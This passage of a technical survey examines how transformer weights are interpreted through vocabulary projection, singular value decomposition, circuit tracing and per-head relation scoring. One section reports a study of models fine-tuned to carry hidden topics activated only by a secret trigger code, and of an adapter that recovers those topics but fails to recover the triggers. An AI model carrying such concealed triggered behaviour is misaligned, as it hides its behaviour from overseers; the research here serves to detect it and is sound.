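To test this, Dar and colleagues took two vectors x and y, set all but the k largest entries of W_E^T x and P y to zero, and compared the dot product of the resulting lists with x · y. In the example, with x = y = (2, 1) and k = 1, the true product is 5. The transpose gives 6 × 6 = 36, which is too large but has the right sign. The pseudo-inverse gives 0 because the remaining entries in the two lists belong to different tokens.

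For 300 vectors of normally distributed random numbers and k = 1,000, the average score was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. Dar and colleagues describe this score as the cosine similarity between the true and approximate products. The cosine between two single numbers is 1 if their signs agree and −1 if they don't, so if each score compares one pair of products, these averages would mean that the signs agreed for about 92% of pairs with the transpose and 55% with the pseudo-inverse. But Dar and colleagues may have compared whole lists of products instead.

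They also report that the pseudo-inverse does better than the transpose for large k, based on tests with values from 512 to 30,000. This would contradict the result at 1,000 if the advantage began at 512, but not if it began somewhere above 1,000. The pseudo-inverse must eventually do better, because it becomes exact once the list is complete and the transpose doesn't.

The pattern had two exceptions. For stream vectors from actual runs, the two methods did about equally well at small k, and the transpose stayed accurate at large k. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse scored higher for most values of k but fluctuated wildly, and Dar and colleagues recommend the transpose there only because it is more predictable. For lists of 50 or 100 tokens in GPT-2 medium, the transpose seems a reasonable choice. But the test favors the transpose in one respect. The test produces both lists in the same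 way, so similar vectors get similar lists even if the top tokens describe neither vector well.

We can also justify the transpose without an inverse, because W_E^T w_in lists how strongly each token's embedding would excite the neuron, as in the previous section. This reading is less reliable for later layers, whose neurons don't receive raw embeddings.

### Lists for heads and neurons

Dar and colleagues computed the expanded OV matrix for each of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium and published the 50 largest entries for each head in a hand-picked set. A head in layer 20 links prepositions to nouns that often follow them, such as "on" to "behalf" and "under" to "regime". One in layer 16 links places in the same region, such as "Chennai" to "Mumbai" and "England" to "Scotland". Another, in layer 19, links the first letter of a word to its last token, skipping the letters between them, such as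 "G" to "vernment" and "W" to "nesday".

These lists show that some heads have readable entries, but not how many. Dar et al. don't count the heads whose lists made no sense, or compare the lists with ones from random matrices. Some of the lists leave out pairs of identical tokens, which hides copying, and others leave out tokens that don't occur in a set of movie reviews. A few tokens can also take up most of a list. One head in layer 19 links British spellings such as "realise" and "colour" to "Whilst", which is the output token in most of its 50 pairs. Ranking pairs by score favors tokens with large embeddings, so such a list may exaggerate how specialized a head is.

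In the lists for the QK matrix, one head pairs numbers with numbers, another pairs names with parts of names, and another pairs years with years. Other lists mix plausible pairs, such as "veto" and "recourse", with puzzling ones, such as "downstream" and "day". Each list ranks entries from the whole matrix, but QK scores are comparable only within a row. The head may therefore attend very little from one token to the other, even in a pair at the top of the list.

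Dar and colleagues looked at whether the tokens that excite a neuron resemble the tokens it promotes. They selected neurons whose two lists of top 100 tokens overlap by at least 15%, and published random examples from this group. One neuron has months in both lists, another has sports, and a third has body parts such as hands and feet. The group contains about 5% of all neurons, or roughly 5,000 of 98,304. Because they selected neurons for overlap, the examples were bound to have matching lists, and they provide little evidence about the other 95%.

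A broader comparison, covering all neurons, found that within each layer a neuron's own two lists shared more tokens on average than lists from two different neurons. This baseline is better than random tokens because it accounts for tokens that appear in many lists. The result suggests that neurons tend to promote words related to those they detect, which makes sense for a model of text that stays on one topic. It doesn't establish that the words in the input list make the neuron fire.

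Paired subheads also shared more tokens than shuffled ones, both for values and outputs and for queries and keys. But this overlap could be a property of the whole head rather than of individual pairs. The dot products of the two projected vectors in each (v_c, o_c) pair, summed over all 64 pairs, equal the trace of the expanded OV matrix. Rotating the head's internal coordinates doesn't change this trace. In a head that copies, the trace is positive, so the two vectors in a pair should resemble each other on average even if no single pair has a topic of its own.

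Dar and colleagues also searched in the other direction, from a topic to a neuron. They averaged the embeddings of a few related tokens, after subtracting the mean embedding of the vocabulary, and ranked all neurons by the dot product of this average with their output weights. For "cm", "kg" and "inches", the top neuron promotes "hours", "pounds", "kilometers" and other units. For "horse", "dog" and "lion", the second-ranked neuron promotes names of animals. The researchers didn't switch these neurons on to see whether the model then wrote about measurements or animals.

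### Comparing weights with a running model

Most of the experiments use no input text, but one compares the projected weights with the vectors that GPT-2 medium computes. Dar and colleagues ran the model on 60 IMDB movie reviews. At every position and layer, they projected the stream vector to the vocabulary and recorded its top 100 tokens. They then took the most active neurons in that layer, combined their top-100 lists, and measured what share of the stream vector's tokens the combined list included. They did this separately for input and output weights, and for the value and output vectors of attention heads. As a baseline, they replaced the stream vector with a random one from the same runs.

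The active weights' token lists covered more of the tokens from the actual stream vector than from the random one. The result was similar when the model's final stream vector replaced each layer's own. Dar and colleagues conclude that the projected weights reflect the projected stream "at least to some extent".

Some of this overlap follows from how they chose the weights. A neuron is active because its input weights point in a similar direction to the stream, and its output becomes part of the stream vector at the end of the layer. Vectors that point in similar directions tend to share top tokens, whether or not the tokens mean anything. The experiment therefore supports using short lists, which seem to preserve enough of the geometry to show such similarities, but it is weaker evidence that the tokens explain what a neuron does.

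### Using the vocabulary to compare models

Two models that start training from different random weights use unrelated axes in their streams, so comparing their weights directly is pointless. If the models share a vocabulary, projecting their weights into it gives them common coordinates. Dar and colleagues tested this with the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random starting point. They projected the weight vectors of two versions, using each version's own embedding matrix, and calculated the correlation between every vector in one and every vector in the other. For each pair of layers, they averaged the absolute values of these correlations. An algorithm then matched the two models' layers one-to-one to maximize the sum of these averages.

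Each layer tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model, for all types of weights. Other pairs of versions gave the same pattern, and without the projection the matching looked random. Dar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that layers at the same depth serve similar functions. The matching worked even though BERT's nonlinear output layer puts the model outside the theory.

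But layers could match by depth without having similar neurons. Suppose all weight vectors share a component, such as one that favors frequent tokens, and this component grows stronger with depth. In both models, let its strength be 1 in an early layer and 2 in a late one, and let the score of two layers be the product of their strengths. Matching early with early and late with late gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, while the opposite matching gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The algorithm would choose the first matching, although the models have only this one property in common. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all the vectors in a layer.

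#### Passing vectors from one model to another

If the vocabulary provides common coordinates, it should also be possible to translate a stream vector from one model to another. For a vector x_A from model A, one computes its token scores with A's embeddings and converts them into a stream vector for model B:

x_B = P_B^T W_E,A^T x_A.

Dar and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse for P_B here because no one has to read the intermediate scores. The product of the two matrices is a single matrix that needs no training and can connect models of different widths.

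Dar et al. fine-tuned the last three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative. They then ran the ordinary 24-layer GPT-2 medium up to some layer, translated its stream vectors, and passed them through the three fine-tuned layers. (In their general description of the method, the other model is the one fine-tuned.) They repeated this with 11 random seeds. In three of the runs, the combined model reached an accuracy of about 70%, where guessing would give 50%, but only if the vectors came from the top layers of GPT-2 medium. The other eight runs did not do significantly better than guessing.

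The three successes show that the translation can preserve information about sentiment, since nothing was fitted to make the two models compatible. But the method failed for 8 of 11 seeds, so it isn't a dependable way to connect models. The successes also came from layers near the output, where the stream has to be close to a set of token scores, so they provide little evidence about the middle of the model.

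Dar and colleagues slightly revised the conclusions they draw from these experiments. In the ACL version, they write that their findings "open the door" to methods that operate only in the embedding space. In a later revision, they write that the findings show we can, at least in part, understand transformers in that space. The earlier wording seems more accurate, given the results on alignment and translation.

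### Reading what fine-tuning changed

The same projection also applies to changes in weights. Dar and colleagues subtracted the original weights of the 12-layer GPT-2 from those of a version fine-tuned on movie reviews, then projected the differences. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect sentiment, words that express sentiment should appear near the top or bottom of the resulting token lists.

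For one neuron, the top tokens for the difference in input weights included "amazing", "movies" and "wonderful". For another, the top tokens included "pointless", "incompetent" and "garbage", and the bottom tokens included "inspiring" and "pioneering". Dar et al. sampled four vectors of each type in each of the three fine-tuned layers and counted those with a relevant pattern. All 12 neuron input vectors had one. Most of the value and query vectors sampled from attention heads also had one, as did some of the key vectors, including two of the four in the last layer.

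None of the 12 output vectors of neurons or the 12 output vectors of heads had such a pattern. Fine-tuning therefore left readable traces in the weights that read from the stream, but not in those that write to it. Dar and colleagues call this curious and don't explain it.

The way training updates weights suggests a possible reason. In plain gradient descent, a neuron's input weights change by a weighted sum of the stream vectors it received, which here came from movie reviews. Its output weights change by a weighted sum of error gradients, which need not point toward any words. But this can't be the full explanation, because the gradients in the last layer depend on the weights of the new classifier on top of the model, and its learned weights did project to words such as "cherish" and "joy" for positive reviews and "bland" and "mediocre" for negative ones.

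The counts come from small samples that the researchers judged by eye, knowing what the model had learned. They accepted a pattern at either end of a list and did not try the same procedure on a model fine-tuned for another task. Words such as "incompetence", "inept" and "pioneering" also recur in the differences of many neurons and heads, which suggests that many of the changes share one direction. If so, twelve readable vectors are much weaker evidence than twelve independent findings would be. Even so, the words fit the task well, and someone with the two models but not the training data could probably have guessed from these lists that the data involved opinions about movies.

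### Training a model to describe the change

A list of tokens for every changed vector leaves the reader to work out what the fine-tuned model does differently. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to describe the change in a phrase or sentence, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. It relies on adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. Training an adapter changes a model's behavior while leaving the original weights fixed.

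In the main experiment, they created 4,760 fine-tuned versions of the same model. Each version refers to one topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message begins with a code that starts with three particular digits. They then trained a single additional adapter on 4,660 of these versions to make any version it was added to answer "What topic were you trained on?" with the right topic. They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 versions, whose topics were not used in its training.

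In a second experiment, each of 8,860 versions had learned 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to make the model produce the headline. The stories never contained it as a sentence. A language model graded all answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the correct one:

| Task and method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Topic: same question without the adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 |
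| Topic: guess from 20 ordinary answers | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Topic: guess from 20 answers, with the code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Topic: adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Headline: adapter | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Headline: summary of a story the model writes | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Headline: adapter trained on topics | 1.25 | 1.08 |

The adapter recovered hidden topics about as well as a method that was given the secret code, and far better than questioning the model without the code. Its score on Qwen3-4B stayed above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, even though it wasn't trained on such triggers. Its advantage was smaller for headlines, because a model that has learned one story will write a version of it when asked for a news story.

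The method needs a lot of training data. With 72 fine-tuned versions instead of 4,660, the topic score on Qwen3-4B was 3.24, and with 18 it was 1.60. Goel and colleagues trained each version for a few cents or less, but they had to know in advance what kind of change to look for. An adapter trained on one of the two tasks was useless for the other. In the topic experiment, the training versions changed each weight matrix only by a rank-one matrix. When fine-tuning changed all the weights without this restriction, the adapter's topic score was still 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but fell to 2.75 on Qwen3-4B.

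Vocabulary projection requires no training examples and can show which neuron or head changed, but someone has to read and combine the token lists. The adapter produces a single description but doesn't indicate which weights it is based on. Goel and colleagues don't know how the adapter works, or whether it responds mainly to the changed weights or to the activations those weights produce. The size of the changes in different layers varied from one version to another, so the answer is probably not stored in one fixed place.

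The adapter also failed to find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained it to report the three digits instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suggest this task may be harder in principle. A program could print "yes" only if the scrambled form of a password matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program could see that it can print "yes", but not which password makes it do so.

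A language model's trigger may be easier to find than such a password, since the model has to detect it with weights that read from the stream. Dar and colleagues found readable changes in those weights. Neither study tested whether projecting those weights would reveal a trigger.

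## Splitting a matrix into separate directions

A list of the largest entries in a head's expanded OV matrix mixes everything the head does. Dar and colleagues also split heads into 64 pairs of vectors, but those pairs depend on an arbitrary choice of internal axes. A singular value decomposition avoids this dependence because it splits the product W_OV into pairs of vectors, and W_OV is the same whatever internal axes one chooses.

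### One direction in, another direction out

The decomposition writes a matrix as a sum:

W = Σ_k s_k u_k v_k^T.

The vectors v_k have length one and are at right angles to one another. The same is true of the vectors u_k. The singular values s_k are positive numbers in descending order. When the matrix acts on a stream vector x, each term adds u_k to the output, scaled by s_k times the dot product v_k · x, so it reads the direction v_k and writes the direction u_k. A head with 64 internal coordinates has at most 64 terms.

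To read a term of an OV matrix, one multiplies v_k by W_E^T, which lists the tokens the term responds to, and u_k by W_U, which lists the tokens it promotes. For a QK matrix, the decomposition turns the attention score into

x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k s_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j),

so u_k is matched against the destination and v_k against the source.

As an example, take a stream with two coordinates and an OV matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It has two terms:

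| Singular value | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 6.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.32, 0.95) |
| 2.24 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.95, −0.32) |

Suppose "Monday" and "red" have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of W_U for "Tuesday" and "blue" are (1, 3) and (3, −1). The larger term responds only to "Monday" and raises only "Tuesday", by 6.71 × 1.41 × 3.16 = 30. The smaller term responds only to "red" and raises only "blue", by 2.24 × 1.41 × 3.16 = 10. These two rules are not apparent from the matrix's four entries, 3, 0, 4 and 5.

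Reversing the signs of both vectors in a term leaves the term unchanged, as with the pairs of Dar and colleagues, so a reader has to look at both ends of the token lists and match the top of the input list with the top of the output list.

Rotating the whole residual stream rotates the singular directions with it, so the token lists stay the same. But folding LayerNorm's gains into W_OV changes the lists, because it stretches some coordinates more than others.

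### How eigenvectors differ

A matrix has eigenvectors only if its input and output are in the same space. W_in maps the stream to a larger number of neurons, so it has no eigenvectors, but it does have singular directions.

An OV matrix has both eigenvalues and singular values. The matrix in the example has the eigenvectors (0, 1) and (1, −2), with eigenvalues 5 and 3. Neither eigenvector points along any of the four token vectors. Eigenvalues help to test whether a head copies, but here they don't show that the matrix links "Monday" to "Tuesday". The head described earlier, which moves coordinates 0 to 3 of the stream into coordinates 8 to 11, has only zero eigenvalues but four singular values of 1.

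The trace links the two decompositions. It equals both the sum of the eigenvalues and Σ_k s_k (u_k · v_k), so a term adds to the sum when the direction it writes is roughly the direction it reads. For a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, the two decompositions are the same.

### Token lists for singular directions

Millidge and Black (2022), in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, proposed singular directions as a better unit of analysis than neurons. They had tried Dar and colleagues' code and found that most neurons' token lists made no sense. They then decomposed the OV, W_in and W_out matrices of GPT-2 medium, multiplied one residual-stream vector from each pair of singular vectors by the unembedding, and looked at the top tokens.

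One head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, journals and social media. The directions of another head in the same layer shared no common topic, but one had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. The direction with the largest singular value usually gave only very common words. QK matrices gave no readable lists. Millidge and Black suggest that these matrices do mostly syntactic work that doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, such as finding the previous token.

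They judged the feed-forward layers more systematically. For each of the 24 W_in matrices, they labeled 40 directions by hand, counting a direction as readable if about 70% to 80% of its top tokens shared a meaning. The share of readable directions rose with depth, and most directions in the first few layers were unreadable. Within a matrix, directions in the middle of the ranking were the most readable. In their summary, Millidge and Black say that about 70% to 80% of the top 50 directions in later layers are readable.

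Labeling these 960 directions by hand took about six hours, so they also had GPT-3 label the top 30 directions of every feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They used one prompt to ask for a shared meaning and another to check the answer. The share of readable directions typically rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. This share hardly changed over the 30 ranks, which contradicts the hand labels. GPT-3 also tended to invent meanings for meaningless lists, and its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. The rise with depth, which both methods found, is more credible than any exact share.

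As a control, Millidge and Black decomposed matrices of random numbers and saw no meaningful lists. This shows that W_U doesn't make every direction look meaningful. But one reader replied that decomposing a table of how often each word occurs in each document also gives readable topics. Readable directions might therefore reflect which words occur together in the training text, without showing what the model computes with them. The control can't rule this out because random matrices aren't trained on text.

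Removing a direction is a better test. Millidge and Black subtracted single terms s_k u_k v_k^T from the head with the fire and ice directions, and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire". Removing the fire term lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than removing other terms did, and removing an ice term raised it. The lists therefore predicted which edit would matter. However, removing one term rarely changed the model's overall behavior, probably because other layers do similar work. Another reader asked what would happen if they removed all the unreadable directions, or all the readable ones. Millidge and Black hadn't tried this, so it isn't clear how much the model depends on the readable directions.

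### One direction as a signal between heads

Singular directions can also show how one head affects another. Merullo and colleagues studied the four inhibition heads in GPT-2 small that steer a mover head away from the repeated name in the task with "John" and "Mary". They replaced an inhibition head's OV matrix with one of its 64 terms at a time and calculated the composition score with the mover head's QK matrix. For a single term s u v^T, this score is

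‖W_QK^T s u v^T‖ / (‖W_QK‖ s) = ‖W_QK^T u‖ / ‖W_QK‖.

The singular value cancels, so the score depends only on how strongly the mover head's queries respond to the direction u. In one inhibition head, a single term scored five standard deviations above the average. A head that detects repeated tokens connected to the inhibition heads similarly, through two of its terms.

To check that these terms carry the signal, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. For all but one of the inhibition heads, removing the highest-scoring term lowered this difference by 7% to 14%. When they instead kept only one term in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 if they kept the highest-scoring term, and to 0.04 if they kept the term with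 the largest singular value.

They also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of u. Multiples of one sign made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. So u represents a position in a list of names. Projecting u into the vocabulary would not reveal this, because u doesn't correspond to any particular word.

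When they swapped the contents of these directions between similar sentences, the correct name's lead fell by 97.5% on average, and the model changed its answer in 35% of cases. With a vector that other researchers had optimized for this purpose, the figures were 111.5% and 45.1%.

The same directions help GPT-2 keep track of longer lists. In another test, the prompt named several objects to buy, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the outputs of three inhibition heads along one direction each. Different regions of the resulting three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different items, but the regions became small and fragmented when the list reached around nine or ten items. Choosing the region for the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight,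 which is roughly the model's normal accuracy with four. This is evidence of what the directions control, but it isn't a way to fix the model, because the researchers had to know the position of the correct answer.

Their search also found a head that earlier studies of the task had missed, and one of its terms scored high with the mover head. The head tended to attend to words that could plausibly come next, for example to "pork" from "eating" but much less from "drinking". Adding the term's output direction to the stream had inconsistent effects on the mover head, so the function of this likely connection remained uncertain even after the researchers ran the model.

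### Concepts need not be singular directions

The decomposition requires its directions to be at right angles to one another, but a model's concepts needn't be. Suppose a head has two equally strong rules: it responds to dogs by promoting "bark" and to wolves by promoting "howl". It writes "bark" along (1, 0) and "howl" along (0, 1). Since dogs and wolves are related, it reads them along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. Its OV matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and decomposes as follows:

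| Singular value | Response to dogs | Response to wolves | Effect on "bark" | Effect on "howl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.63 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

One term responds to both animals and promotes both sounds, and the other corrects for the difference between them. The two terms add up to exactly the original matrix, but neither is one of the two rules.

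A decomposition may also return too few directions to give each concept its own. In a reply to Millidge and Black, a reader gave the example of a model that represents 10,000 concepts in 768 coordinates, where a decomposition can return at most 768 directions. Millidge and Black agreed, but thought a singular direction might still be a useful average of similar concepts, as the larger term in the table is.

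Another reply pointed out that the directions are poorly defined when two singular values are close. If they are equal, rotating the two pairs of singular vectors together gives an equally valid decomposition. For the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1), the singular directions are the coordinate axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates them by about 32 degrees. Millidge and Black answered that the singular values in their example were too widely spaced for this to be the main explanation of their results.

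Ranking the terms by size can also mislead. A singular value measures how strongly a term responds to an input of a given size, but some directions receive much larger inputs than others. In a QK matrix, a term with a singular value of 5 adds 10 to the attention score if the destination and source have components of 1 and 2 along its directions. A term with a singular value of 0.5 adds 50 if both components are 10. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B differed from what one would expect of random matrices at the smallest singular values as well as the largest. Where they differed, their singular directions overlapped with the main directions of variation in the models' activations.

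#### When the two coincide

Training could make concepts line up with singular directions even though nothing in the architecture requires it. To study this, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model with 20 concepts in 10 coordinates in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. The model had to reconstruct which concepts were present, and one attention head had to attend whenever one particular concept was in the destination and another was in the source. The model learned the concept vectors and the head's weights at the same time.

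After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular directions matched the two concepts. Those concepts had also moved to be at right angles to all the others, which makes the reconstruction easier. With 20 pairs of concepts in 50 coordinates, every pair lined up with its own singular directions, and the most important pairs had the largest singular values.

Franco and colleagues also proved what the best head looks like for one pair of concepts. If x_1 is the destination concept and S is the sum of x x^T over all destination concepts x, then u_1 is proportional to S^(−1) x_1. If the concepts are spread equally in all directions, S is a multiple of the identity, so u_1 points exactly along x_1. If they are spread unevenly, u_1 can point in a different direction from x_1. In toy models whose concepts were spread as unevenly as the researchers estimated for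 GPT-2, the average cosine between concepts and singular directions stayed above 0.75.

The toy model has only one head, so training can arrange its concepts to suit that head. In a real model, many heads read the same stream, and concepts that are at right angles for one head may not be for another. Even in the toy model, some concepts had to share directions when they outnumbered the head's coordinates.

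In real models, nobody knows the concept vectors in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If a head attends because of a few concepts that line up with singular directions, a few terms should account for most of its preference for the attended token over the others. In the heads that Pythia-160M uses for the "John" and "Mary" task, one to four terms were typically enough. The contributions became concentrated in a few terms during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this concentration, so it isn't just an effect of a few large singular values. The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values.

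The count of one to four may be too low, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and other terms can be negative. If the contributions are 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2 and the first term alone exceeds it, so the count is one even though the other three terms are also large. The test with random rotations is stronger evidence because it uses a separate measure of concentration that includes all the terms. Neither result shows that any particular direction represents a concept.

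### Building circuits from singular directions

A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a task. Earlier studies usually treated a whole head as one component. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) instead tried to find which singular directions GPT-2 small needs. They decomposed every QK, OV, W_in and W_out matrix, including biases, and multiplied each term by a learned number between 0 and 1. Training rewarded low numbers and predictions close to the original model's. In every matrix except the QK matrices, they replaced what this scaling removed with activations from a slightly altered prompt.

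They did this separately for the "John" and "Mary" task, a task where the model has to continue with a number larger than an earlier one, and a task where it has to choose the right pronoun:

| Task | Directions masked out | Exact match with the full model | Accuracy: masked / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| names | 91.3% | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| larger number | 95.2% | 33% | not given |
| pronouns | 96.8% | 86% | 75% / 77% |

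The learned masks preserved the model's predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping random ones. The 33% for larger numbers looks poor, but it may understate performance because many different numbers can be correct.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined one of the name movers, head 6 in layer 9. One of its directions responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a text as to later ones. Another separated names from actions such as "went" and "gave", averaging 3.5 for names and −4.4 for actions. They based these interpretations on sentences rather than token lists. In the pronoun task, changing the strength of certain directions switched the prediction between "he" and "she" every time. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed singular directions are meaningful units, and that their masks don't establish each direction's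 causal role.

They also applied the method to feed-forward layers. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* does the same and proposes the method as a training-free alternative to sparse autoencoders. In feed-forward layers, however, one singular direction of W_in feeds many neurons, and the effects of separate directions don't simply add up after the activation function.

#### Tracing a single prompt

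*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used the singular directions of QK matrices to trace connections between GPT-2's heads on the "John" and "Mary" task. A later method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe how it explains why a head attends from one position to another:

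1. It splits the stream vector at each end into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. It projects each output onto each of the head's singular directions, which gives one candidate signal for every combination of component and direction.
3. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and removes the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. It repeats the process for the attention of the heads that sent the removed signals.

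The removed signals become the connections of the circuit. Most of them used a single singular direction. On the "John" and "Mary" task, the circuits averaged 154 connections in GPT-2 small, down from 639 with the method's predecessor, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, down from 7,086. The signals affect attention by construction, so their effect on the answer is the more informative test. Removing subsets of them often measurably changed the model's performance, although it changed the stream vectors very little.

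The circuits also showed differences that a list of important heads would miss. In GPT-2, the signals depended on which of the two names came first. When Franco, Rohr and colleagues gave models the task in four languages, the models used the same components in each, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

To test whether the signals are readable, the researchers had a language model describe each one from texts where it was strong. They counted a signal as interpretable if a language model judge accepted the description significantly more often for such texts than for random ones. By this test, 63% were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly easy to pass, since a description only has to do better than chance, but most of the signals in Gemma-2 2B, the largest model, still failed it.

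Token lists would be harder to use for Pythia and Gemma because both use rotary position embeddings. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query and key composition for such models. ACC++ avoids this problem by applying the position-dependent rotation to the stream vectors, which leaves one fixed QK matrix per head to decompose. But that matrix's singular directions apply to the adjusted vectors, so the token list for a direction changes with the token's position.

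## Mapping the functions of all heads in a model

Researchers who interpret a single head usually start from a behavior they have already noticed, such as copying names. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (released in December 2024 and published at ACL in July 2025), Elhelo and Geva instead survey every head in a model. Their method, MAPS, uses the expanded OV matrix to score each head on relations chosen in advance and to look for functions that nobody listed beforehand. They tested it on GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2), Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

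### Scoring heads on known relations

A relation is a list of token pairs, such as countries and their capitals. For each pair, MAPS looks up the source token's column in W_U W_OV W_E and checks whether the target is among the k highest entries. The relation score is the share of pairs that pass. Suppose a head in a model with 50,257 tokens gives these ranks:

| Source | Target | Rank of the target | Passes at k = 10 |
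|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | "Paris" | 1 | yes |
| "Egypt" | "Cairo" | 4 | yes |
| "Chile" | "Santiago" | 9 | yes |
| "Bulgaria" | "Sofia" | 18 | no |
| "Japan" | "Tokyo" | 50,255 | no |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6, and would be 0.8 at k = 25. To find heads that suppress the target, MAPS reverses all the signs, which moves "Tokyo" to rank 3 and gives a suppression score of 1/5.

The score uses only ranks within a column, so adding a constant to the column or rescaling it doesn't change the score. This removes two of the difficulties with reading single entries. Long unembedding vectors can still push some targets to the top or bottom of many columns.

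Elhelo and Geva collected pairs for 20 relations, ranging from a word's first letter to antonyms, capitals and Spanish translations. They kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens. They set k to 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. For the Llama models, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more variants of each word, they used 3 and 25 instead. Like the successor score, MAPS passes each embedding through the first feed-forward layer before multiplying, except in Llama-3.1 70B, where the results were better without this step.

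A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. This can be a low threshold, since Pythia's tokenizer leaves 32 country-capital pairs and a head needs only five correct. To check whether embeddings alone could produce such scores, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones whose entries had the same average and spread. In five models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

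The table gives the number of heads that passed for some of the relations:

| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying names | 71 | 23 | 3 | 14 |
| country to capital | 60 | 31 | 5 | 26 |
| adjective to comparative | 45 | 28 | 8 | 25 |
| word to first letter | 4 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| word to homophone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Most heads that passed the test for at least one relation are in the middle and upper layers. In the Llama models, heads that share a value matrix through grouped-query attention often implement the same relation, or one promotes what another suppresses. Between 20% and 36% of the heads that passed implement at least one suppression relation.

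Many heads pass the test for several relations. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads have relations from more than one of four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation), compared with 11% in both Llama models. Elhelo and Geva take this as evidence that one head can have several functions, but a single broad function could sometimes explain it. If the top tokens in the column for "France" are "French", "Paris" and "France", the head gets a point for both the language and the capital, although it may only promote words related to the one it attends to. A comparison with random matrices can't rule this out, because random matrices don't map words to related words.

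The survey also found heads that studies of particular tasks had missed. In GPT-2 small, it identified all three name movers, both negative name movers and 21 other name-copying heads. The original study had identified six of those 21 as backups, which take over when the main name movers are removed. The survey missed one backup name mover and one backup negative name mover.

### Comparing the scores with head outputs

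The relation score predicts what a head would write if it attended to a token. To check this on a running model, Elhelo and Geva put each source token into short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They projected each head's output at that token to the vocabulary, measured how often the target was among the top k tokens, and correlated this frequency with the relation score across all heads.

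They did this once with normal attention and once with the head forced to attend only to the source token. The forced version leaves the choice of position out of the test. What remains is mainly whether the processed embedding is a good substitute for the vector that reaches the head. Some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B are:

| Relation | Correlation, forced attention | Correlation, normal attention | Highest relation score of any head |
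|---|---|---|---|
| word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| copying names | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| occupation to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

For most relations, the correlation with forced attention was between 0.71 and 0.95. Elhelo and Geva note that some of the weak results come from relations that no head implements well, as in the last two rows. That can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation for homophones was 0.85 even though no head scored above 0.08 on them.

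Normal attention made a larger difference in some other models. For copying in Pythia 6.9B, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.45. One head in GPT-2 small shows how this can happen. It has a relation score of 0.88 for copying names, but when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted the name in only 23% of cases. When the prompt was a list of names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again, it did so in 92%. The head probably attends to the name differently in the two prompts.

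#### Names made of several tokens

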